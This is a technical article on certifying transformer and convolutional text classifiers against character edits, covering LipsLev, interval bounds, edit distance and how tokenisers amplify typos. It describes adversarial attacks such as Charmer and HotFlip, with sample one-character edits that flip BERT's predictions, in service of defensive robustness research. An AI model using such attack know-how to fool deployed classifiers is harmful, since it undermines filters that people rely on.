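# Certified robustness of transformer text classifiers: tokenisers, character-level input and the Lipschitz constants of attention

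## What it means to certify a text classifier

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. Many classifiers are transformers, the family of neural networks that includes large language models. They are accurate on ordinary text, but a single mistyped or deliberately altered character can change their prediction. Researchers in certified robustness try to rule out such changes by proof. A *certificate* is a proof that a classifier makes the same prediction for a given text and for every other text in a stated neighbourhood of it, such as all texts within two character edits.

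*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives certificates of this kind for small convolutional networks, an older and simpler design than transformers, and names three obstacles to doing the same for transformers. How much anyone can prove about a transformer's answer to an altered text depends on whether those obstacles are real and whether they can be avoided.

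### From characters to class scores

A classifier has to label the headline "Elections in Spain: Spanish citizens choose their next president this sunday" as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. It is built on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and was trained further on AG-News, a collection of news items in those four classes.

The headline starts as a string of characters. A program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "elections" is usually a single token. The model then replaces each token with its *embedding*, a vector that represents it. Attention layers mix these vectors. The standard kind, dot-product attention, replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the text. The weights come from applying a softmax to the vectors' pairwise dot products, which turns them into positive shares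 that add up to 1. BERT has twelve attention layers, with ordinary layers in between that act on one vector at a time. A final layer produces a score for each class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, write the whole chain in one line:

$$f(S) = \hat{f}(G(S)\,T)$$

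Here $S$ is the input string, $G$ is the tokeniser, $T$ is a table with one embedding per row, and $\hat{f}$ is the rest of the network, from the attention layers onward. An attacker edits $S$, but $\hat{f}$ receives only the embeddings that $G$ and $T$ produce from it.

In their ICLR slides, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher show four AG-News-style texts that this BERT classifies correctly but misclassifies after one character in each is changed. The numbers are the probabilities that the model assigns to its top class.

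| Original word | Edited word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | E2lections | World, 1.000 | Sci/Tech, 0.986 |
| today's | todaK's | Sports, 1.000 | World, 0.538 |
| tweet | tweet with a backslash before the last letter | Business, 0.966 | Sci/Tech, 0.977 |
| TensorFlow | Te sorFlow | Sci/Tech, 0.999 | Sports, 0.997 |

A human reader would not reclassify a story about Spanish elections as technology because of a stray 2, but the typo changes the model's input more than the reader's. According to the documentation of *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering test texts, typos split common words into unusual sub-word tokens. A small change to the string can therefore be a larger change to the tokens the model processes.

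The 2024 paper measures how often this happens, which is hard to judge from four hand-picked examples. Its attack, Charmer, searches for the most damaging character edit. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences marked positive or negative, a standard BERT classified 92.43% of the sentences correctly, and Charmer flipped 64.02% of those with one edit. With up to ten edits allowed, it flipped all of them, using 1.47 edits on average.

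Models newer than BERT do better against random typos. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that, with typos at a rate of 20% of characters, a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 16.0% of its answers and one with 9 billion changed 6.0%. Those typos were random, so the figures don't bound how many answers a deliberate search for harmful typos could change.

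### Edit distance, margin and two kinds of accuracy

A proof needs an exact definition of a small change. For text, changes are usually measured by *edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo" and from "Hallo", and at distance 2 from "Haloo". Chauve and Zhang (2025), in *On the size of the neighborhoods of a word*, give the example of "align" and "assign", which are at distance 2 because "align" becomes "assign" by substituting an s for the l and inserting another s. These examples count edits to characters, but the same definition works for sequences of tokens or words.

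Certification also depends on the *margin*, the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. For the basketball headline in the table, the margin of Sports over World was about 1 before the edit. After the edit, Sports scored 0.462 and World 0.538, a margin of −0.076. A prediction is safe within a neighbourhood exactly when its margin over every rival stays above zero for every text in that neighbourhood.

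A classifier's worst-case accuracy is the share of test texts that it classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any change an attacker is allowed to make, such as any single character edit. Researchers can rarely compute this number, so they report two others.

*Adversarial accuracy* is the share of test texts still classified correctly under a particular attack. For the BERT above, it was about 33% under Charmer with one edit (the model classified 92.43% of texts correctly without an attack, and Charmer flipped 64.02% of those). This is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, which may well be lower because an attack can miss an edit that would flip the prediction. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains for images that a stronger attack lowers the reported accuracy and so tightens the bound.

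*Verified accuracy* is the share of test texts classified correctly and proved stable at a stated radius. Every text it counts is safe, but it can underestimate robustness because it leaves out safe texts for which the method fails to find a proof. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) proves that verified accuracy is a lower bound on expected accuracy against any adversary who stays within the stated limit, whereas the empirical figure covers only a fixed set of attacks.

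Worst-case accuracy lies between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and occasionally it can be computed exactly. For one small convolutional network on AG-News, with one character edit allowed, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher report 32.33% verified accuracy by their own method and 47.90% adversarial accuracy under the Charmer attack. They also tried every possible edit and found that the exact worst-case accuracy was 47.87%. The attack had therefore broken nearly every example that could be broken, and almost the whole gap came from robust examples that their method could not verify. Without the exhaustive check, nobody could have determined this from the other two figures.

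A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a classifier can be certified on a text that it gets wrong. Verified accuracy therefore counts only texts that are both certified and correctly classified. Edit distance does not measure differences in meaning. "Not" and "now" are one character apart, so a classifier certified against one-character edits may have to give the same answer to two sentences that a reader would tell apart.

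### Why trying every edit fails

Testing a classifier on every allowed edit of a text is a valid way to certify it, provided the test finishes. A text of $n$ characters has $2n+1$ places for an edit, because each of the $n$ characters can be substituted or deleted and a new character can be inserted in any of the $n+1$ gaps around them. With an alphabet of $s$ characters, that makes at most $(2n+1)(s+1)$ neighbours at distance one. The bound counts some strings twice, since deleting either l from "Hello" gives the same "Helo". In the data on which Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues tested Charmer, the longest SST-2 sentence has 489 places for an edit and the alphabet has 55 characters, which gives up to 27,384 neighbours. The longest AG-News text has 844 characters and the alphabet has 82, which gives up to 140,187. A small network can process that many, but a large transformer would need a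 full run for every neighbour of every text to be certified.

The approach becomes infeasible at the second edit. For a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 60, the same counting gives at most 12,261 neighbours for one edit, about 152 million for two and about 1.9 trillion for three. These totals include repeats, but the number of distinct neighbours also grows exponentially with $k$, because appending $k$ characters to a text can produce $s^k$ different strings.

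Discarding part of the neighbourhood doesn't help much either. Chauve and Zhang study a condensed version, used to search DNA databases, that omits any string whose beginning is already in the neighbourhood. Even with a two-letter alphabet, their upper bound on its size for a ten-letter word is 29 at distance one, 387 at distance two and 3,162 at distance three. In the AG-News experiment above, the exhaustive check finished for one edit but ran out of time for two.

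### The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

We can certify a text's whole neighbourhood without running the classifier on every text in it. Suppose we know that any single edit changes the margin by at most 1. If one run of the classifier gives a text a margin of 2.6, then no two edits can change its predicted label.

This relies on the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, given a distance for measuring each. The constant is *global* if it holds over all inputs and *local* if it holds near one of them. A function can have a local constant but no global one. For example, $x^2$ has a Lipschitz constant of 2 between −1 and 1 but none over all numbers, because it gets steeper without limit.

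For images, the input distance is usually an ordinary distance between lists of pixel values. This doesn't carry over directly to text, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes, and edit distance replaces it. The argument still holds because, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), nothing in its derivation requires images or a norm.

The derivation is short. Write $g(S)$ for the margin on the text $S$, and $L$ for the Lipschitz constant of the margin with respect to edit distance $d$. For any other text $S'$,

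$$|g(S) - g(S')| \le L \cdot d(S, S')$$

If $S'$ is at most $k$ edits away, the margin has therefore fallen by at most $kL$:

$$g(S') \ge g(S) - kL$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $g(S) > kL$, and then no text within $k$ edits can bring the rival class out on top. The *certified radius*, the largest number of edits for which a method proves that the prediction on a given text cannot change, is here the margin divided by the constant, rounded down:

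$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{g(S)}{L} \right\rfloor$$

With more than two classes, one does this for each rival class and keeps the smallest result. If the margin is an exact multiple of the constant, say 3 with a constant of 1, three edits might produce a tie. The inequality is strict, so the proved radius is then 2 rather than 3.

With the same margin of 2.6 and a constant of 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.6, so the radius is 2. Three edits leave at least −0.4, so this calculation can't establish whether the text is safe from three edits. With a constant of 50, a single edit might reduce the margin to −47.4, and the radius is 2.6/50 = 0.052, rounded down to 0.

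That second classifier need not be fragile, because its $L$ may be an overestimate. Computing the exact constant of a deep network is rarely feasible, so $L$ is in practice an upper bound. The proof is valid with any upper bound, but a loose one certifies robustness only to smaller changes than the exact constant would. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of their separate constants, so the usual method is to bound each layer and multiply. Layers with constants 2, 3 and 0.5, for example, give a bound of 3. If any layer has no finite constant, this method gives no bound for the whole chain.

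### Certified against what?

A radius of 2 means little unless its unit is known. *CluCERT* (2025) counts modified tokens and allows only substitutions. *AdaptDel* (2025) also counts tokens, but lets the attacker insert and delete them. *Text-CRS* (2023) covers changes to whole words, including changes of order. All three use randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and derives the certificate from the vote shares. *WARP* (2026) applies the margin-and-Lipschitz argument to a transformer, but its radius is the length of a change to a vector inside the model.

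These units don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. "Te sorFlow" is one character edit away from "TensorFlow", but the edit splits one word into two, so a certificate against any number of word substitutions would not cover it. A radius in vector distance may contain no other text if the nearest embedding that a real edit could produce lies outside it. Even careful descriptions can blur the unit. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes the radius of Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher as a number of edits to the input tokens, which is right only because every token in their networks is a single character. A claim of certified robustness therefore always needs to state a unit (character, token, word or vector) and a radius.

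### The argument against transformers

What Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher certify is character edits, by the formula above. They could bound the constant of a convolutional classifier. Their case against extending the method to transformers comes down to three premises:

1. Standard transformers take tokens as input, and tokenisers are non-differentiable. The calculation of Lipschitz constants therefore has no way to get from the characters, where the edits happen, to the embeddings.
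2. One could drop the tokeniser and feed the transformer raw characters, but transformers perform badly on such input.
3. Dot-product attention has no bounded Lipschitz constant, so the product over the layers is not finite, whichever units the transformer takes in.

If all three hold, their certificate cannot be applied to a standard transformer. The ICLR slides list the first and third as open questions, namely whether the Lipschitz constants of a tokeniser and of self-attention can be computed. They also list whether the approach scales to larger models.

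## A working certificate for character edits, in convolutional networks

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher call their method LipsLev. To find the Lipschitz constant of the margin, they follow one character edit through the network and bound its effect at every layer. A transformer would need such a bound for each of its layers.

The network reads raw characters, and a table $E$ gives each character an embedding. A convolution then slides a window of width $q$ along the text and computes one vector at each position:

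$$c_i = K_1x_i + K_2x_{i+1} + \dots + K_qx_{i+q-1}$$

The $x$'s are embeddings, and the matrices $K_1,\dots,K_q$, together called the kernel, are the same at every position. Zero vectors pad both ends of the text, so every character passes through all $q$ slots of the window. Next, a ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and sum pooling adds the vectors from all positions into a single vector $z$. The last layer gives class $y$ the score $w_y \cdot z$.

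### Edit distance for vectors

Edit distance only asks whether two symbols are equal, which is too coarse once the symbols are vectors that can be nearly equal. Comparing two sequences position by position doesn't work either, because an insertion shifts everything after it. LipsLev uses the *ERP distance* (edit distance with real penalty), a measure originally meant for time series. It aligns two sequences as edit distance does, but charges for each step by the size of the vectors. Matching $a$ with $b$ costs $\|a-b\|$. Leaving $a$ unmatched costs $\|a\|$, as if its partner were the zero vector. The distance is the cost of the cheapest alignment:

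$$d(A,B)=\min\begin{cases}\|a_1\|+d(A_{2:},B)\\ \|b_1\|+d(A,B_{2:})\\ \|a_1-b_1\|+d(A_{2:},B_{2:})\end{cases}$$

Here $A_{2:}$ is the sequence $A$ without its first vector. When one sequence runs out, each vector left in the other adds its $p$-norm to the distance. The norm is the sum of the absolute entries for $p=1$, the ordinary length for $p=2$ and the largest absolute entry for $p=\infty$. LipsLev has a version for each.

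With one-number embeddings of 1 for c, 3 for a and 2 for t, "cat" becomes (1, 3, 2) and "at" becomes (3, 2). Comparing them position by position, with a zero added to the end of the shorter sequence, gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The ERP distance is only 1, because the alignment with the smallest total leaves c unmatched and pairs a with a and t with t.

Ordinary edit distance is a special case. Each character is a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, and a vector's size is its largest entry, so every mismatch and every unmatched character adds exactly 1 to the distance.

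### One edit, layer by layer

At the embedding layer, inserting or deleting a character costs the size of its embedding, and substituting one for another costs the size of the difference. The largest of these costs is the layer's constant:

$$M(E)=\max\Big\{\max_a\|e_a\|,\ \max_{a,b}\|e_a-e_b\|\Big\}$$

For the three letters above, $M(E)$ is 3, which is how far inserting or deleting an "a" moves the embedded text. By the triangle inequality, $k$ edits move the embedded text by at most $k \cdot M(E)$.

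The convolution is where the length of the text could have mattered. A substituted character lies in $q$ windows, once in each slot. In the window where it occupies slot $j$, the output changes by at most $\|K_j\|$ times the change in the embedding, where $\|K_j\|$ is the most by which that matrix can stretch a vector. Adding over the windows gives

$$M(K)=\|K_1\|+\|K_2\|+\dots+\|K_q\|$$

An inserted character also affects only the $q$ windows that contain it, however long the text is, so a convolution passes the test. By contrast, in dot-product attention a new character enters the weighted average at every position.

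The remaining layers are easier to bound. A ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers and leaves zero at zero, so its constant is 1. Sum pooling also has constant 1, because two sums can't differ by more than the cost of an alignment between their terms. For the last layer, the margin of class $y$ over a rival $\hat y$ is $(w_y-w_{\hat y})\cdot z$. By Hölder's inequality it changes by at most $\|w_y-w_{\hat y}\|_r$ times the change in $z$, with $1/p+1/r=1$. The constant for the whole network is the product:

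$$L = M(E)\cdot M(K)\cdot\|w_y-w_{\hat y}\|_r$$

A deeper network has one factor $M(K)$ for each convolution.

Suppose a toy network uses the same three letters and a kernel of width 2 with both weights equal to 0.5. One class's score is the pooled sum, and the rival's score is fixed at 2. The constant is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. On "cat" the four windows, including the padded ones at the ends, give 0.5, 2, 2.5 and 1. The pooled sum is 6, so the margin is 4. Dividing by 3 and rounding down gives a certified radius of 1. Deleting the "a" leaves the prediction intact, with a margin of 1. Deleting the "t" as well leaves "c", with a margin of −1, so 1 is the largest radius that could be certified for this input.

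### Insertions can cost more than the sum of kernel norms

The sum $M(K)$ is a correct bound for substitutions. It can be too small for insertions, because an inserted character also pushes its left and right neighbours apart, which changes the contents of other slots in the windows they shared.

In one example, a kernel 16 characters wide has weights that alternate between 1 and −1, and a long text alternates between *a* and *b*. The embeddings are ½ for *a* and −½ for *b*, and the margin is the pooled sum. Then $M(E)$ is 1 and $M(K)$ is 16, so the formula gives a constant of 16. A window that starts with *a* yields 8, and one that starts with *b* yields −8, which the ReLU turns into 0. Inserting a second *a* beside an *a* in the middle of the text replaces fifteen windows with sixteen new ones. Eight of the old windows yielded 8 each, for a total of 64. The alternation breaks inside nearly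 all of the new windows, so their terms partly cancel and together they yield 36. This single edit lowers the margin by 28, which exceeds the formula's limit of 16.

A larger constant repairs the argument for a network with one convolution. If each old window is paired with the new window that starts at the same character, the two agree up to the insertion and differ only in later slots. Pairing windows that end at the same character confines the difference to earlier slots instead. Either way, one new window is left over, and its output counts in full. With whichever pairing gives the smaller total, the differences and the leftover output add up to at most $\frac{q+1}{2}M(K)M(E)$. The constant is still finite and independent of the text's length, but for a kernel of width 10 it may be 5.5 times the one in the formula.

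LipsLev's published figures use the smaller constant. They are valid proofs of robustness to substitutions, but they cover insertions and deletions only for networks where that constant holds. A network trained on news may never resemble the artificial case above, but that would need proof.

### Building the constant into the training

A network trained in the usual way generally has a large Lipschitz constant. LipsLev avoids this by dividing each layer's output by that layer's constant throughout training. In the toy network, this would mean dividing the embeddings by 3. The whole network then has constant 1, so the certified radius is the margin, rounded down. One run of the classifier produces both the prediction and its certificate.

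Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher also tried adding a penalty on the Lipschitz constant to the training loss. On SST-2, with $p=2$, the resulting network classified 87.2% of the sentences correctly, but its constant was 129 and the method verified none of the sentences.

The way the certificate is calculated helps explain this. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies both the margin and the constant by ten, so the radius stays the same. Training on the ordinary loss increases the scale because larger margins lower the loss, while the penalty reduces it, and neither acts directly on the ratio of margin to constant. Dividing by the constants fixes the scale, so the margin can grow only if the network becomes less sensitive to edits relative to the evidence it collects. A better estimate of the constant wouldn't be enough by itself either because, as *Lipschitz Thinking* explains,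 training has to move the decision boundary away from the data before certificates can become large.

### Interval bounds, the earlier method

Before LipsLev, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) used a different method to certify small convolutional networks against typos. *Bound propagation* takes a set of possible inputs and computes, layer by layer, limits on every value in the network. The interval version keeps one lower and one upper limit for each value.

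The method starts from all the texts that one substitution can produce. Each text, written as a row of embeddings, is a point in a high-dimensional space. Together with the original text, these points are the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional relative of a triangle. Moving every corner $\delta$ times as far from the original stretches the simplex so that it contains every text with up to $\delta$ substitutions. For example, two substitutions with displacements $d_1$ and $d_2$ turn the original $x_0$ into $x_0+d_1+d_2$, which is the midpoint of the stretched corners $x_0+2d_1$ and $x_0+2d_2$. The number of corners grows only with the number of single substitutions, although the number of texts inside grows exponentially with $\delta$.

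Each corner passes through the first layer, and the smallest and largest results become the limits for each value. Later layers pass on these limits. Finally, the method gives the correct class the lowest score the limits allow and every other class the highest. If the correct class still scores highest, no text in the region can change the prediction. The limits are usually very loose for a network trained without them, so Huang and colleagues add the worst-case scores to the training loss. They begin with the ordinary loss alone and gradually reduce its weight to a quarter.

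They then compared training methods by trying every permitted typo. The table gives their character-level results, in percent, for up to three substitutions on SST and up to two on AG-News. The attack is HotFlip, which searches for harmful substitutions.

| Training | SST: clean | SST: under attack | SST: exhaustive | AG-News: clean | AG-News: under attack | AG-News: exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
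| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| On attacked texts | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| With interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

After training on attacked texts, the SST network seemed almost immune to HotFlip, but the exhaustive search found edits that changed its predictions for nearly two thirds of the sentences that had withstood the attack. For example, HotFlip missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" made the network classify the review as positive. Training with interval bounds lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points on SST and 1.9 on AG-News, and the networks remained robust under exhaustive search.

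These figures are far better than LipsLev's, but they cover a much smaller set of edits. Huang and colleagues allow each character to be replaced by only one other, from a neighbouring key on an American keyboard. On AG-News that produces at most 722 texts for one substitution and 260,282 for two, counting the original. With arbitrary insertions, deletions and substitutions, the longest AG-News text has up to 140,187 variants at one edit and about 20 billion at two.

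Their construction also can't handle insertions directly. The stretched simplex requires subtracting one text from another, position by position, which is impossible when the texts differ in length. Padding doesn't solve this. If "at" is padded to four slots, the last two are empty. The fourth slot is still empty after any single edit, so it is empty at every corner of the simplex, however far one stretches it. Two insertions can turn "at" into "chat", which fills the fourth slot and so lies outside the region the method has checked.

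For a single edit, one can avoid the problem by generating every neighbour, including insertions, and computing limits from the whole set, but this loses most of the saving in computation. In their slides, Abad Rocamora and colleagues group interval bounds with randomised deletion as methods that need many runs of the network, while LipsLev needs one.

### What LipsLev verifies

The main experiments use networks with a single convolutional layer on four datasets: AG-News, SST-2, IMDB (long film reviews) and Fake-News. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher train every network with three random seeds and evaluate the first 1,000 test texts of each dataset (50 for Fake-News). The AG-News results below are percentages of test texts. All the methods in a row are applied to the same networks.

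| Norm | Clean accuracy | Edits | Under Charmer attack | Exhaustive check | Interval bounds | LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=\infty$ | 65.23 | 1 | 47.90 | 47.87 | 27.77 | 32.33 |
| | | 2 | 32.97 | out of time | – | 11.60 |
| $p=1$ | 69.63 | 1 | 54.47 | 54.43 | 18.93 | 34.50 |
| | | 2 | 37.77 | out of time | – | 12.53 |
| $p=2$ | 74.80 | 1 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 |
| | | 2 | 46.47 | out of time | – | 13.93 |

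The ordinary length, $p=2$, gives the best network by every measure. LipsLev verifies 38.80% of the texts at one edit, about 23 points below the exact figure, and 13.93% at two edits. Since the constant is 1, about a quarter of all the texts were classified correctly with a margin between 1 and 2. If the smaller constant holds for these networks, the worst-case accuracy at two edits lies between 13.93% and 46.47%.

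The exhaustive column includes insertions, so it is also relevant to the problem with them. LipsLev's one-edit totals are all below the exact ones, so nothing in the table contradicts the smaller constant. But the table gives only totals, and LipsLev could still have certified some texts that an edit can break. Comparing the two lists text by text would show whether it did so for one edit.

Interval bounds did worse than LipsLev here, but the comparison is not quite even. The networks were trained for LipsLev's certificate, and Huang and colleagues had already found that interval bounds verify little on networks not trained for them. It would be fairer to train one network for each method and test both on the same edits.

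LipsLev's advantage in speed is clearer. For the $p=2$ network, the exhaustive check took 29.12 seconds, interval bounds took 31.54 seconds, and LipsLev took 0.0097 seconds, so it was about 3,000 times as fast as either. For the other two norms the factor is above 10,000, in line with the paper's claim of four orders of magnitude. Interval bounds were slightly slower than trying every edit, so they had no advantage in this setting.

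Results on SST-2 and IMDB were weaker than on AG-News. Within a dataset, longer texts were easier to verify, even though they have more neighbours. This may be because of sum pooling. Every window can add evidence for the correct class, so the margin can grow with the text, while the cap on one edit's effect stays the same. But IMDB reviews are also long, so length can't be the only factor.

The method did worse on networks with more convolutional layers. Each added layer contributes another worst-case factor to the product, but one edit rarely reaches the worst case at every layer at once. Dividing by these factors therefore shrinks the signal in an ordinary text more than necessary, and the margin with it, while every edit still counts for a full unit. Huang and colleagues expect their interval bounds to loosen with depth as well. For certifying a transformer, depth matters about as much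 as whether a constant exists, because finite constants for all twelve of BERT's attention layers could still multiply into a number too large to verify a single text.

### The price in accuracy

The best LipsLev network classifies 74.80% of AG-News texts correctly before any attack, compared with 89.5% for the ordinarily trained character network of Huang and colleagues. The Lipschitz constraint accounts for only part of this gap, because the two networks also differ in design. Huang and colleagues also use one convolutional layer, with 100 kernels of width 10, but their network averages over positions instead of summing and has two further layers of 100 units after the pooling. They also convert the text to lower case. These differences alone probably don't explain a gap of almost 15 points. The penalised SST-2 network also suggests that the constraint lowers accuracy, since its high accuracy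 came with a Lipschitz constant that made certification impossible.

A network trained with LipsLev therefore makes more mistakes on clean text than an unconstrained one, and the proof covers only about half of the texts it classifies correctly, against an attacker who can change one character. The unconstrained network may withstand more attacks in practice, but without an exhaustive check there's no way to tell on which texts.

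Later work has added little to the method. In July 2026 the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* presented LipsLev as the Lipschitz-based defence for text, and in October *Lipschitz Thinking* called it a first step. The code, training scripts and trained models are public. The catalogue entry *LipsLev* at EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) lists the centre's support for the project as inactive.

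## How one changed character alters the tokens, and whether the change is bounded

Abad Rocamora and colleagues list the non-differentiable tokeniser as an obstacle to certifying transformers and call for a way to compute its Lipschitz constant. If we use edit distance for both the input characters and the output tokens, that constant is the *token amplification*, the largest number of token edits that one character edit can cause. It depends on how the tokeniser splits text, and nearly all current models use one of three methods.

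### Byte-pair encoding, WordPiece and unigram

*Byte-pair encoding* starts from a large training text, cut into single characters or bytes. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, merges that pair into a new token everywhere, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The merge table ranks these merges. To tokenise a new text, the program cuts it into characters, finds the highest-ranked merge that applies anywhere, carries it out at the leftmost place, and repeats until no merge applies. OpenAI's GPT models use this method. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so most common words have their own, but it cuts "aboard" into "ab" and "oard" and "vessel" into "ves" and "sel", as Berglund and van der Merwe (2023) note in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*.

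*WordPiece*, which BERT uses, also builds its vocabulary by merging pairs of tokens, but it picks the pair that most improves the likelihood of the training text. It then discards the order of the merges. To tokenise a word, it finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, removes it, and repeats this on the rest. If no entry matches at any step, the entire word becomes a single "unknown" token.

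The *unigram* method gives every token a probability and picks the segmentation with the highest product of probabilities. If "election" has probability 0.001, "elect" 0.004 and "ion" 0.01, the word stays whole because splitting it gives a product of only 0.00004. Training starts with far more candidate tokens than the final vocabulary needs, estimates their probabilities, and repeatedly drops the ones that contribute least.

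SentencePiece, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues give as their example of a tokeniser, is a toolkit that offers both byte-pair encoding and unigram tokenisation, so a model that uses it may split text with either algorithm.

### One typo, six tokens

The table below shows what each of seven byte-pair encoding merges does to the word "election" and two misspellings of it. A dash means that the merge doesn't apply.

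| Merge | election | e2lection | electiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| i + o | e l e c t io n | e 2 l e c t io n | e l e c t io m |
| io + n | e l e c t ion | e 2 l e c t ion | – |
| e + l | el e c t ion | – | el e c t io m |
| c + t | el e ct ion | e 2 l e ct ion | el e ct io m |
| el + e | ele ct ion | – | ele ct io m |
| ele + ct | elect ion | – | elect io m |
| elect + ion | election | – | – |

The correct spelling, "election", becomes a single token. In "e2lection" the 2 separates e from l, so the merge e + l no longer applies, and neither do the three merges that build on it. This leaves six tokens, which are six token edits away from the original one (one substitution and five insertions). The typo at the end of "electiom" takes only three edits, because "elect" is still a single token. With the same vocabulary, WordPiece's longest-match rule splits each of the three spellings into the same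 tokens as the merges do.

### What a certificate needs from a tokeniser

A tokeniser is not differentiable because a derivative describes the effect of an infinitely small change, and the smallest possible change to text is one character. Gradients therefore stop at the embeddings and don't reach the text. This hinders attackers who use gradients to find the most damaging edit, and any training method that needs gradients with respect to the text.

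A tokeniser is also discontinuous, in the everyday sense that the smallest possible edit can make its output jump, but a certificate is still possible as long as the size of the jumps is bounded. The lack of a derivative doesn't prevent a certificate either, because a Lipschitz constant doesn't require one. For example, the absolute value of $x$ has no derivative at zero, but its Lipschitz constant is 1.

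LipsLev's lookup of character embeddings is as discrete as any tokeniser, yet the method bounds how far one edit can move the embedded text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues refine this bound for each text by considering only substitutions of characters that occur in it. The lookup is easy to handle because one changed character changes exactly one embedding.

A subword tokeniser can turn one changed character into several changed tokens, so a certificate for character edits needs a bound on this amplification. Tokenisers are non-differentiable, but that doesn't rule out such a bound, because a function can have a Lipschitz constant without being differentiable. The difficulty is finding that constant.

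### Amplification under random noise

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much typos change the output of real tokenisers. They replaced each character, with 10% probability, by a random one. For comparison, they deleted each word with the same probability. The table gives the token-edit distance between the clean and noisy text, divided by the number of tokens in the clean text.

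| Tokeniser | Words deleted | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Byte-pair (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Byte-pair (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Byte-pair (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 |

Noise in a tenth of the characters changed the equivalent of at least two thirds of the tokens. On average, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

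These are averages over random edits, so they can't be used as the amplification in a proof. An attacker would pick the position that breaks up a long word, as in "e2lection", and a certificate has to cover that choice. The averages do show that amplification is common in all five tokenisers, not limited to a few odd words.

In another experiment, Tao and colleagues kept the share of corrupted characters fixed but grouped them into runs. The token-edit distance per token fell from 0.73 for single characters to 0.36 for runs of twelve. Edits to the same word have overlapping effects, because once a word has been broken up, few of its original tokens remain for further edits to change. Multiplying the number of edits by the worst case for one edit gives a bound that doesn't account for this overlap.

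Counting tokens also exaggerates the harm typos do. At the same token-edit distance, a word edit moved a model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit. If a certificate is meant only to cover a typo such as a stray "2", but does so by covering six arbitrary token edits, it must also allow for the loss of six content words.

### A worst-case bound for byte-pair encoding

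Berglund and van der Merwe formally defined byte-pair encoding and studied how far a local change spreads through the tokens. They proved a limit on how far the change spreads when text is added at the end. For text added at the front, they found merge tables that let the change spread through the entire text, but left open the question of which tables do this. Nidhögg (2026) answers that question in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, and also bounds the number of tokens that an edit anywhere in the text can change.

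The bound relies on an ordering condition: every merge that produces a token must rank above every merge that uses it. The table for "election" satisfies this. For example, both merges that use "el" or "ele" come after the merge that makes it. For a table of $m$ merges that meets the condition, Nidhögg proves that

$$d_{\text{token}}(G(S),G(S')) \le \frac{(m+1)(m+2)}{2}\; d_{\text{char}}(S,S')$$

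where $G$ is the tokeniser and both distances are edit distances. The amplification is therefore finite, and it doesn't depend on the length of the text.

The ordering condition makes the proof possible because it lets the tokeniser work through the merge table in a single pass. The tokeniser applies the first merge wherever possible, then the second, and never has to return to an earlier one. One can therefore tokenise two texts that differ by one character in parallel and track how the difference grows with each merge.

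At every stage, Nidhögg divides the two token lists into blocks they share and clusters where they differ. The weight $w$ is the total number of tokens in the clusters, counting the longer version of each. The token-edit distance is at most $w$, since each cluster can be edited separately. Before the first merge, there is one cluster and $w = 1$.

With $c$ clusters, one merge raises the weight by at most $c+1$. Only a merge of two copies of the same token, such as l + l, can raise the number of clusters. In a long run of l's, the program pairs them up from the left. If one text has an extra l at the front of the run, the pairs in the middle look the same in both texts, but one of the two texts has an unpaired l at the far end. The lists now differ in a new place, which adds a cluster.

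In the worst case, every merge adds a cluster. The weight then grows by 2 at the first merge, 3 at the second, and so on up to $m+1$. Adding the initial 1 gives

$$1+2+3+\dots+(m+1)=\frac{(m+1)(m+2)}{2}$$

For a single merge, the bound is 3. Inserting a c into "ab" reaches this bound when a + b is the only merge, because "ab" is one token and "acb" is three. For the seven merges in the "election" table, the bound is 36. Because that table has no merge of two equal tokens, a sharper result of Nidhögg's limits the change to 12 tokens, compared with the 6 caused by the typo above.

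Nidhögg constructs tables of $m$ merges for which one inserted character changes at least about $m^2/10$ tokens, so a bound that holds for all merge tables cannot be much better than quadratic in $m$. A much tighter bound has to use details of a particular table.

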